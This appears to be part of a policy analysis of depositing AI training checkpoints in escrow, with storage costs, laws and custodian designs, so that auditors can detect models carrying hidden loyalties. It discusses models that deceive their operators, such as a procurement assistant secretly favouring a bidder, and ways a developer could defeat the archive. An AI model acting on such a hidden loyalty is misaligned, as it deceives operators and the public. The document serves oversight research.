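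Users could also defeat Clipper's escrow. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed to find the right key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to prove that the field was genuine. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try about 65,000 random values until a false one passed. The call was then still encrypted, but the escrowed keys could not open it. A developer could similarly defeat a checkpoint archive by depositing an unreadable or irrelevant file, which the custodian would then guard at great expense.

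## What it costs to keep the checkpoints

The cost of storage depends on how much of a training run is kept. An advocate of preserving retired models has estimated that storing one finished model, with whatever is needed to run it, costs about $10,000 over thirty years, including spare copies. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a comprehensive record of a training run would probably create major storage bottlenecks. They mean a record of every training step, which might include the gradients, the optimizer state and the data as well as the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters trained for 100,000 steps, that record takes up roughly 700,000 times as much space as the finished model.

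### From bytes to dollars

Most training software keeps two copies of each weight, a two-byte copy for the main calculations and a four-byte copy that can register very small adjustments. Adam, the usual optimizer, adds two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, at four bytes each. A full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model, while the two-byte weights alone take two terabytes. *ExCP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists similar sizes for real models. GPT-3's checkpoints, for example, took 2.3 terabytes for 175 billion parameters, about 13 bytes each.

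AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.021 to $0.023 per gigabyte a month for standard storage in the eastern United States, with lower rates for larger volumes, according to Toor of the storage company Cloudian. AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists the cheapest archive at $0.00099 per gigabyte a month, but files stored there take 12 to 48 hours to retrieve.

| What the custodian stores | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive storage, per year |
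|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint, weights only | 2 TB | $550 | $24 |
| 65 checkpoints, weights only | 130 TB | $35,000 | $1,500 |
| 65 full checkpoints | 910 TB | $236,000 | $11,000 |
| All 100,000 steps, weights only | 200,000 TB | $50 million | $2.4 million |
| All 100,000 steps, full checkpoints | 1.4 million TB | $353 million | $17 million |

At these prices, thirty years of storage for one model would cost about $700 in the archive or $17,000 in standard storage, so the $10,000 estimate is reasonable. Banerjee and Aarne's warning is also reasonable, because keeping a full record of every step in standard storage would cost more each year than a $100 million training run. Large customers can pay less. In 2026, IBM advertised $10 per terabyte a month, with retrieval included, for anyone storing at least 2,000 terabytes. At that price, storing the weights from every step would still cost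 $24 million a year.

Real runs can also be longer than 100,000 steps. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3's pretraining, which ran to step 656,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model and to step 1,413,814 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Moving the files would be a bottleneck even if storage were free. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sending a trillion-parameter checkpoint between two AWS regions takes 87.5 minutes. At that speed, sending 65 checkpoints would take about four days in total, spread over months of training, but sending 100,000 one after another would take more than 16 years.

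### What open projects already keep

Several open projects have published intermediate checkpoints for researchers, which shows what spacing is practical. An early example is *Pythia* (2023), a family of models built to study how training works, with 154 checkpoints for each model. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), eleven of these cover the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart.

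Li and colleagues calculated that the checkpoints of the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, take up about 11 terabytes including optimizer state and would cost $5,000 a month to store. They expected storage for a leading model to cost tens of millions of dollars. But 11 terabytes cost about $250 a month at AWS's standard price, so their forecast looks far too high for any plausible escrow agreement.

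*OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart. Its successor *Olmo 3* includes all the intermediate checkpoints its developers saved and the final model from each stage. A trillion-parameter model trained for 100,000 steps would produce 100 checkpoints at 1,000-step spacing. Keeping their weights in standard storage would cost about $53,000 a year.

Some projects save post-training checkpoints more often. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists the released checkpoints for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which are 60 steps apart, a third of the spacing in the ministry case.

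Other developers publish only the result of each stage, and even that set may be incomplete. *Coopshift* (2026) assembled a base model, a fine-tuned model and a further-trained model from each of seven families. In the SmolLM2 family, the fine-tuned model's documentation names as its parent a model that had been adapted to longer texts, not the base model the study used. An escrow agreement should therefore say that a new stage begins whenever the developer changes the data or the method. Otherwise, the custodian could lack the direct parent of the next model.

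### Storing only what changed

A custodian can save space by keeping one complete checkpoint and, for each later one, a patch that lists only the weights that changed. The savings depend on the kind of training and the time between checkpoints.

The savings are largest between neighbouring steps of reinforcement learning, because of rounding. The two-byte format most models use is so coarse that a weight of 0.01 usually has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes. A typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003. That changes the four-byte copy, but the two-byte copy often stays the same for many steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the two-byte weights did not change from one step to the next, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.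 Jiang and colleagues found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the weights changed per step in six other models.

A simple patch needs two bytes for each new value and four for its position. If 1% of the weights change, the patch is about 33 times smaller than the checkpoint. Compressing the positions and values saves more. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of roughly 100 times, and Miahi and Belilovsky reduced a 14-gigabyte checkpoint to a patch of 140 megabytes. Neither method loses any information, so the restored two-byte weights still match their hash.

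This makes it affordable to record every step for some of post-training. In the ministry case, complete weights for every step of the 2,200-step stage would take up 4,400 terabytes. Patches 50 to 100 times smaller than a checkpoint would take up 44 to 88 terabytes and cost $12,000 to $24,000 a year in standard storage. The auditor could then look for the change in individual steps instead of in an interval of 180 steps.

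Supervised fine-tuning usually moves the weights further at each step, so its patches would be larger. Pretraining checkpoints are harder still to compress, because many more weights change between them. *BitSnap* (2025) reduced checkpoints of a small GPT-2 model more than eightfold, but only when they were within ten steps of a complete copy. Waddington and Constantinescu (2025), in *Lossless Compression for LLM Tensor Incremental Snapshots*, studied public checkpoints that were much further apart and reduced them to just under 60% of their original size on average. Some weights from late in the training of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model shrank to less than a tenth of their original size. Applying the average to the 21 pretraining checkpoints in the ministry case would save about 17 terabytes, or less than $5,000 a year, which may not justify the extra complexity.

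Patches have two other drawbacks. Each one works only on the version before it, so a damaged patch makes every later checkpoint unreadable until the next complete copy. Patches also make it less useful to give each checkpoint its own key, because an auditor opening step 1,100 would need the last complete copy and every patch since then, which would also give her all the checkpoints in between. A complete copy every 200 steps would limit both problems and add about 22 terabytes over the stage.

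The patches also leave out most of what a replay requires. *AuroraRL* (2026) found that only 1.27% of the weights that changed in the four-byte copy during one step also changed in the two-byte copy. An auditor would have to start from a full checkpoint to rerun the training, though she could use the patches to check her result after each step.

Some methods shrink the optimizer state as well, but they discard information. Li and colleagues made the full checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model about 70 times smaller by setting small changes to zero and rounding the rest, and the model did as well as the original on standard tests. *An Efficient Compression of Deep Neural Network Checkpoints* (2025) reports compression ratios of about 50 and 90 in different tests. Lossy compression is useful for recovering from a crash but a poor choice for evidence, because the restored file would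 no longer match the hash of the original, and the small changes discarded might be part of a loyalty that standard tests would miss.

### What the storage price leaves out

The charges for moving and checking files are modest. AWS's *Amazon S3* pricing page lists uploads from the internet as free. One example on the page uses a rate of $0.09 per gigabyte for downloads to the internet, so downloading the seven checkpoints needed for the ministry search would cost about $1,260. Sending a second copy of all 130 terabytes to another American region would cost $2,600, at $0.02 per gigabyte, and keeping it there would double the storage bill. Rehashing the whole archive would cost $520 each time.

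AWS already spreads each file across several buildings, which protects against fire and broken disks, and can lock it against changes. But all those buildings belong to one company, which might also invest in the developer or supply it. A second copy with an unrelated custodian would protect better against pressure on the first custodian.

The largest omitted cost is security, because a custodian is unlikely to keep frontier weights in an ordinary cloud account. There seems to be no published budget for a secure checkpoint archive, so any figure is a guess. Guarding one door around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. A custodian that employed 20 people at $200,000 each and spent another $1 million a year on its building and equipment would need $5 million a year. If a dozen developers split that equally, each would pay about $420,000 a year, twelve times the standard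 price of storing 130 terabytes. Most of that expense would stay the same whether a developer deposited 20 checkpoints or 200.

The custodian also needs chips that can run old models. In February 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said his company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, according to TechTarget's *Cloud infrastructure suffers AI growing pains*. The A100 came out in 2020, so an auditor can probably still rent suitable hardware after five or six years. After thirty years, she would probably need an engineer to adapt the software to newer chips, which would be good enough for comparing answers but not necessarily for an exact replay. TechTarget also reports that cloud providers have quietly raised some prices, so a thirty-year budget shouldn't depend on storage continuing to get cheaper.

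Testing the checkpoints would cost an auditor far less in computing than replaying part of the training. Testing all 65 checkpoints on 1,000 pairs of bids, at 20,000 tokens a pair, would take 1.3 billion tokens. At half a cent per thousand tokens, which RAND gave as an upper limit in 2024, this would cost $6,500. Secure facilities and larger models could make the testing several times more expensive, but it would still be a small part of a million-dollar audit. Replaying one of the 21 pretraining intervals would cost about $5 million.

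### A schedule that a developer could afford

For the ministry's model, a reasonable schedule would combine several kinds of deposit.

| Deposit | Number | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoints of the base model and the end of each post-training stage | 5 | 70 TB |
| Weights-only samples from within the stages | 60 | 120 TB |
| Patches for every step of the 2,200-step reinforcement learning stage | 2,200 | 44–88 TB |
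| Hashes of all the checkpoints, including those that nobody keeps | More than 100,000 | A few megabytes |

The total is 234 to 278 terabytes, which would cost $62,000 to $74,000 a year in standard storage. Using two custodians would cost at most $148,000 a year, about 0.15% of a $100 million training run. Even if security and staff added $420,000 for each custodian, the total would stay below 1%. The risk of theft would be a much stronger objection to this schedule than the price.

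The gaps between checkpoints would be largest in pretraining. With 20 sampled checkpoints and the base model, they would be about 5,000 steps apart in a run of 100,000, and the archive would not capture a behaviour that appeared and vanished between two of them. Matching the 1,000-step spacing of the open projects would take another 80 or so checkpoints and cost about $42,000 a year.

The schedule also makes replay slower. The auditor would have to start from the last full checkpoint, at the beginning of the stage, and repeat roughly 1,000 steps before reaching the suspicious 180. For an interval in the middle of pretraining, she would have to start from the random initial weights. Depositing the optimizer state with all 60 samples would avoid this for about $185,000 more a year. That would be worth paying if the developer had trained in a repeatable way, since replaying half of pretraining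 could cost $50 million. Otherwise, the custodian would be paying to guard 720 terabytes that are more useful to a thief than to an auditor, because an exact replay would fail anyway.

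## Who could compel a deposit and who could demand its release

As of December 2026, no law seems to require developers to deposit their checkpoints, though they could afford to. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on access, which lets an outsider examine what a company has. Retention (keeping something) and deposit (placing a copy with someone else) are separate duties. An access law does little for an auditor of old checkpoints without a retention rule, because the company may already have deleted them.

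In the United States, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started, can go to prison for up to 20 years. Civil courts can penalise a party that deletes evidence when it should expect a lawsuit. But an executive who deletes old checkpoints as routine housekeeping, before anyone has complained, would be hard to punish under either rule.

### The EU's power to examine a model

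The European Commission has the strongest power of access, under the EU's AI Act. *Article 91*, in the Commission's consolidated text, lets it request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that refuse, by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

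Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets the European Commission demand access to the weights, the machines that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In a loyalty audit, this would stop the developer from learning whom the auditor suspects, but it would also remove the session logs that Hurel and colleagues recommend as a protection against theft.

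It is less clear whether these powers extend to old checkpoints. The regulation covers all the elements of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" that an evaluation needs. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat everything after the start of the main pretraining run as part of a single model's lifecycle, so the AI Office could argue that a checkpoint from that run is part of the model. But the regulation does not require a developer to keep the checkpoint. Under the AI Act, the European representatives of foreign developers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but this only describes the model and cannot be run.

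The regulation gives the Commission five years to fine a developer for misconduct. Each new investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A retention rule for checkpoints could sensibly last as long, since otherwise the Commission could still impose a fine years after the best evidence had been deleted.

The losing bidder in the ministry case would have trouble getting an investigation started. The Act gives a formal right to complain to companies that build their own products on a model, but the bidder is not one of them. The bidder could write to the AI Office, which would decide whether a biased procurement assistant posed a systemic risk. The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where Forethought's worst cases would arise.

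### The American bill that reaches the weights

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closer to requiring deposits. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the programme needed, which could include model weights, training data and code. A company that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

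The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. The Secretary could therefore ask for the current weights every month during training, and so build up an archive without further legislation. But the bill doesn't require this or oblige the developer to keep checkpoints the Secretary hasn't asked for. It also sets no security standard for the department. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill doesn't specify what would then happen to the weights.

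The programme could look for secret loyalties, because one of the dangers it would test for is "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators. A model that hides its preference for a contractor from the ministry operating it would meet this definition, even if its designers knew about the preference.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A broader draft from Sen. Blackburn's office contains sections with the same titles, so Congress may still consider the idea if this bill fails.

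The federal government reviews new models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for each review, but the president signed a version allowing 30 after the industry objected. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the framework was confidential and asked the president to publish it. While the framework remains secret, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers see or keep any model weights.

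### State laws and the White House accord

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security rules. Under an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, those rules could require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and forbid her to copy, retain or remove anything.

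That is close to the opposite of escrow. The law does have a retention rule, but it covers the auditor's reports. DLA Piper notes that the developer must keep the unredacted reports while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, and that no state body has an explicit right to see them.

The audit also has a different purpose, to check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. In the earlier text, that framework covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The text excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from those risks. It does require developers to report a model that deceives them in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, but a model loyal to the chief executive would be deceiving its customers instead.

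California enacted two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), as GovBuddy reproduces it, requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert auditors, but explicitly does not require developers to hire one. If a developer does commission an audit and someone later sues over harm the model caused, the court can consider the audit as evidence. *AB 1405* (2026) requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets rules for their independence. Its legislative digest on CalMatters mentions no right to examine a model and no duty to keep one.

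In the one-page White House accord of 29 September 2026, six technology companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams and outside auditors check the monitoring, and give a committee of each company's board oversight of the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, although it leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. It also names no common auditor or standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

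| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Access to models | Retention | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, including weights | Documentation only | No |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Bill, last reported in committee | Yes, including weights | No | Only if the Energy Secretary asks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | For a private auditor, under the developer's security rules | Audit reports only | No |
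| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | No new right | No duty to keep models | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | For an outside auditor, on unspecified terms | No | No |

A legislature that wanted checkpoint escrow could start by requiring developers to keep their checkpoints, which is the least burdensome duty to add and the easiest to defend. Requiring developers to deposit checkpoints with an independent party would face stronger legal objections.

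### Trade secrets and compensation

Developers would argue that a compulsory deposit takes their property. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as such property. Monsanto needed the Environmental Protection Agency's approval to sell its pesticides, so it had given the agency health and safety data about them. It objected when the agency proposed to use the data when considering rivals' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

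The Court's answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. After 1978 the law explicitly allowed the agency to use and disclose the data. Monsanto knew this and still submitted data to get approval, so the Court found no taking for those submissions. Even for data submitted in the earlier period, Monsanto could only seek compensation afterwards and could not stop the agency from using or disclosing it.

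This suggests that a deposit law should apply to future models, state in advance who may open a deposit and why, and promise confidentiality. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that, instead of promising confidentiality, allowed the state to publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. Encryption would also help, because a trade secret's value lies in excluding others, and a custodian who can't read the file is still excluded.

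A developer could still reply that the right to sell an AI model isn't a benefit granted by the government. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from raisin growers in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). It described the approval of dangerous pesticides as a special case and refused to treat ordinary raisin sales as a benefit that the government could trade for property. A judge might compare a frontier model to either product, depending on what such models had done by then. If thieves took a deposit, the developer would have a much stronger claim for compensation, so the law would need to settle who pays for the loss.

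Requiring developers to deposit hashes avoids most of this, because a hash reveals nothing of value. Requiring them to keep checkpoints in their own vaults would also be easier to defend than requiring them to deposit the checkpoints.

### What trade agreements allow

Several trade agreements stop governments from demanding the source code of foreign software as a condition of allowing its sale. One is the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020. It could stop Canada from imposing escrow on American developers, though it would not stop the United States from doing so.

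Weights may not count as source code, since training, not a programmer, produces them. But a useful deposit also includes the software that assembles the weights into a working system, and a deposit for replay would contain the training code, which clearly counts as source code.

Under an exception in the agreement, regulators and courts may require a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection or judicial proceeding, as long as they protect it from disclosure. This permits Canada to order a developer to keep its files after a losing bidder for the ministry's contract complains. The exception probably doesn't permit a routine deposit of every new model before anyone suspects a problem, although a government could argue that a yearly check is an inspection.

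The digital trade chapter doesn't cover government purchasing, however, so a ministry can refuse to buy a model unless the developer deposits its checkpoints. This also weakens the constitutional objection, because the developer can decline the contract. Procurement may be the easiest way to begin, and it would cover the models whose loyalty matters most to the state. But the government writing the contract can also waive the condition.

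### Source code deposits for voting machines and trading

American states have used software escrow to guard against manipulation as well as bankruptcy. After a voting machine in one North Carolina county lost more than 4,000 votes in 2004, the state required vendors to deposit their source code, build instructions and documentation with an independent escrow agent. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the code in escrow matches the code in the machines, and a wilful violation is a felony. The state also gave the political parties a right to have the code examined, so a governor who wanted to rig the machines would have to avoid detection by experts chosen by the opposition.

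One major vendor, Diebold, objected that some of the software belonged to other companies, such as Microsoft, and was not Diebold's to deposit. It failed to get court protection and withdrew from North Carolina in December 2005. AI developers also rely on other companies' software, so an escrow law should cover replacement parts or require suppliers to cooperate. North Carolina could buy voting machines from another vendor, but a country might find it harder to replace a leading AI model it had lost access to.

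A disputed election in Florida shows that a state can hold source code that the injured party never sees. In 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County recorded no choice for Congress, in a race decided by 369 votes. The loser, Christine Jennings, asked for the source code, but a judge refused because it was a trade secret and he considered her theory speculative. She had to rely on the state's own expert review, which found no software fault that explained the missing votes. Rules for opening an archive should therefore specify how much evidence a complainant needs and who chooses the experts.

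In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, proposed that firms trading by algorithm keep an archive of their source code and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. This was milder than escrow because the firms would have kept the code themselves. They objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that the government could not be trusted to protect what it copied. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which the commissioners would have to authorise each demand, but this didn't satisfy the critics, and in 2020 the CFTC withdrew the whole proposal.

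The failure of the CFTC's proposal is discouraging for checkpoint escrow, which would require more of companies. It also suggests that companies care a lot about who approves access. A rule that required a judge's order for access might have survived, at least if the CFTC had proposed it first.

A third precedent, which has received less attention, comes from American stockbrokers. For many years, those that kept their records electronically had to appoint an outside party with independent access to them. That party promised the regulator in writing that it would hand over the records if the broker did not. A custodian would do the same with checkpoints when a developer refuses an audit. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to let brokers appoint one of their own executives instead. That makes sense for ordinary bookkeeping, but it would defeat the purpose where an executive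 is the suspect.

### Who could force the archive open

Once an archive exists, people other than the auditor will want its contents. An escrow agreement binds only the parties who sign it, and a court can order a custodian to produce material that the agreement requires it to keep sealed.

Civil lawsuits are the most predictable source of demands. In the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Later that year she ordered it to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Old checkpoints would interest the same plaintiffs, who could test whether an early version had memorised their articles. American courts usually let the other side's experts read source code on an isolated computer, and they could treat checkpoints the same way.

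If the developer can retrieve its deposit at will, a court will probably treat the file as still under its control and order the developer to retrieve it. An agreement that gives the developer no such right protects the deposit better, but a plaintiff can then subpoena the custodian. Criminal investigators can subpoena it too, sometimes with an order not to tell anyone. The custodian has less reason than the developer to spend money fighting these orders, so the agreement should require it to notify the developer where the law allows, contest any demand that goes beyond an audit, and offer a supervised test in place of a copy.

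Moving the archive abroad changes which courts have power over it and often adds new ones. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if it is stored in another country. A vault in Zurich run by an American cloud company could therefore face demands from both Swiss and American authorities. Britain can issue secret orders that require companies to maintain access to encrypted data. In February 2025, after reports that Britain had served Apple with such an order, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to British users.

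Emergency powers are harder to guard against, because a government can change the rules that protect the deposit. Before the Second World War, American law required the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. Congress lifted that protection in 1942, and the following year the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in Washington. A law that reserves checkpoints for audits would protect them in ordinary times, but an emergency law could quickly override it.

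Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the programme that could collect the weights would also have to draft options for controlling superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". Officials would find it much easier to take over a developer if the department already had its models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, or to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth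 declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

The Pentagon made its demand openly, and nobody had accused either side of installing a secret loyalty. But the dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer over a model's behaviour, and why a developer would hesitate to give the government its weights. Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon needed its cooperation to get a different version of Claude. If another department had held the base model and the later checkpoints, officials could have considered training their own version without the restrictions, which would have required skilled staff and many chips but not Anthropic's consent.

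An archive meant to help detect AI models secretly loyal to a company's chief executive could therefore help a president create models secretly loyal to the president. The risk is greatest with the base model and full checkpoints, which are the easiest to train further and among the most useful to an auditor.

### When the government is the principal

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, make a related argument about evaluating models. They say the executive branch has good reason to check models for loyalty to an AI company or a foreign state, but not for loyalty to itself. They add that every American institution in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of that branch, and that its evaluations are classified.

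They add that the executive has many ways to influence developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. An official might not have to ask for a loyal model, because a company that expected favourable treatment in return could bias its model anyway, as firms in other regulated industries learn to anticipate what their regulators want.

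The mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, partly supports this argument. Hurel and colleagues report that in 2025 the government refocused the center on national security, including the search for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. That does not prevent the center from testing American models, but searching them for loyalty to the president is far from that mandate.

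The European Commission now has the legal power to examine the weights of American models sold in Europe, and no American president can dismiss its staff. Dillingham and colleagues are therefore less convincing when they treat the American executive as the only authority that matters. The American government could still threaten trade retaliation, and the Commission's power doesn't cover models built only for the American military.

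They propose an evaluator that answers to Congress, either in an existing agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. It would test the models that government offices use and publish its findings where possible. They think developers might welcome it, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty into a model could reply that the evaluator would find it. Today's methods couldn't reliably detect such a loyalty, but the reply would be more credible if the evaluator could compare the model with earlier checkpoints. The proposal doesn't mention checkpoints.

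### Choosing the custodian

A regulator or government safety institute would be the strongest custodian against a disloyal chief executive because it can impose penalties, keep classified secrets and survive the developer's bankruptcy. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in its first two years, so at least one such body has worked with developers. But the institute is part of a government department, and if that government is the principal, it controls both the suspect model and the evidence.

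A body under Congress is better placed to investigate a president, at least when his party doesn't control both chambers. But Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funding, and it could do the same to an evaluator that embarrassed the majority. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive powers to an official it can remove. A congressional custodian could probably store checkpoints, test them and publish results, but another agency or a court would have to compel developers to make the deposits.

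A private auditor or escrow company does not answer to the government, but the developer usually pays it. California's SB 813 lets auditors accept market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The EU's regulation goes further and has the Commission review any contracts a proposed expert has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Neither rule protects a private firm from government pressure. In 2025, the White House issued orders restricting several large law firms' access to federal buildings and contracts. Some of the firms sued and won, while nine firms made agreements with the administration. A custodian with government clients could also have to choose between suing and making an agreement.

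Courts are more independent than either and are used to deciding who may see secret evidence, but they are poor places to store two-terabyte files that foreign spies want. It would be better for a judge to approve each opening while someone else keeps the archive. Even then, the American government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence from a trial when disclosure would endanger national security. If a model loyal to the president were running on military systems, the president would have an obvious reason to invoke it.

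Several countries acting together would be the best safeguard against any one of them. Countries already share deposits of microorganisms under the Budapest Treaty of 1977. An inventor seeking a patent that involves a microorganism can deposit a sample with one recognised institution, which must keep it for at least 30 years, and every member state accepts that deposit. Model weights are more sensitive because governments may fear that they could change the balance of power. The United States is unlikely to let foreign officials hold the weights of its leading models, and a smaller country would have little reason to trust an archive that the United States alone controlled.

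### Splitting the decision to open it

The main argument for splitting the decryption key among these custodians is that they have different weaknesses. The encrypted files could stay in the developer's country while courts, universities and foreign institutions held shares of the key. The foreign holders would have no model to run, and the home government could seize the files but not read them. It could also destroy them, so a second encrypted copy should be kept abroad.

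A government that is the principal might want to open the archive for its own purposes, or to keep it shut during an audit. Suppose the government controls c of the n shares, and any k shares open the archive. It can't open the archive alone if k is greater than c, and it can't block the other holders when they all agree if k is at most n − c. Both conditions can hold only if n is at least 2c + 1. For example, if the government controls two shares, there must be at least five in total.

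The other holders won't always behave as they should. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of giving in to an improper government request, and an 80% chance of approving a proper audit that the government opposes.

| Shares needed, when the government controls two | Chance that the government gets the archive open | Chance that the audit goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 0% |
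| 4 of 7 | 8% | 74% |
| 5 of 7 | 1% | 33% |

Raising the number of holders who must agree makes abuse less likely but deadlock more likely. Adding holders can reduce both risks, as a change from three of five to four of seven does, but only if the new holders are independent of the government.

Deadlock is a serious problem because an audit that fails to start half the time would not deter anyone much. Holders have reasons to delay even when nobody pressures them. A university may fear a lawsuit from the developer, and a foreign regulator may want to use its vote as leverage in a trade dispute. In the ministry case, the contracts would continue while the holders argued.

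An agreement could reduce the problem by making audits the default. Holders might have 30 days to object in writing, and a court in a country chosen beforehand would then decide whether the objection was reasonable. Scheduled audits would need no vote, so a holder would have to break the agreement openly to stop one. Holders could also approve a comparison inside a sealed facility more readily than the release of a file, because a mistaken approval would expose some test results rather than the weights.

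None of this helps if the government does the training itself. A defence ministry might take a model whose checkpoints are all in escrow, fine-tune it on a classified network and never deposit the result. An auditor could want the archive's last checkpoint from before the ministry's changes as a reference, but she would have no legal way to get the model the army uses. Only a legislature or court with power over the ministry could give her that access.
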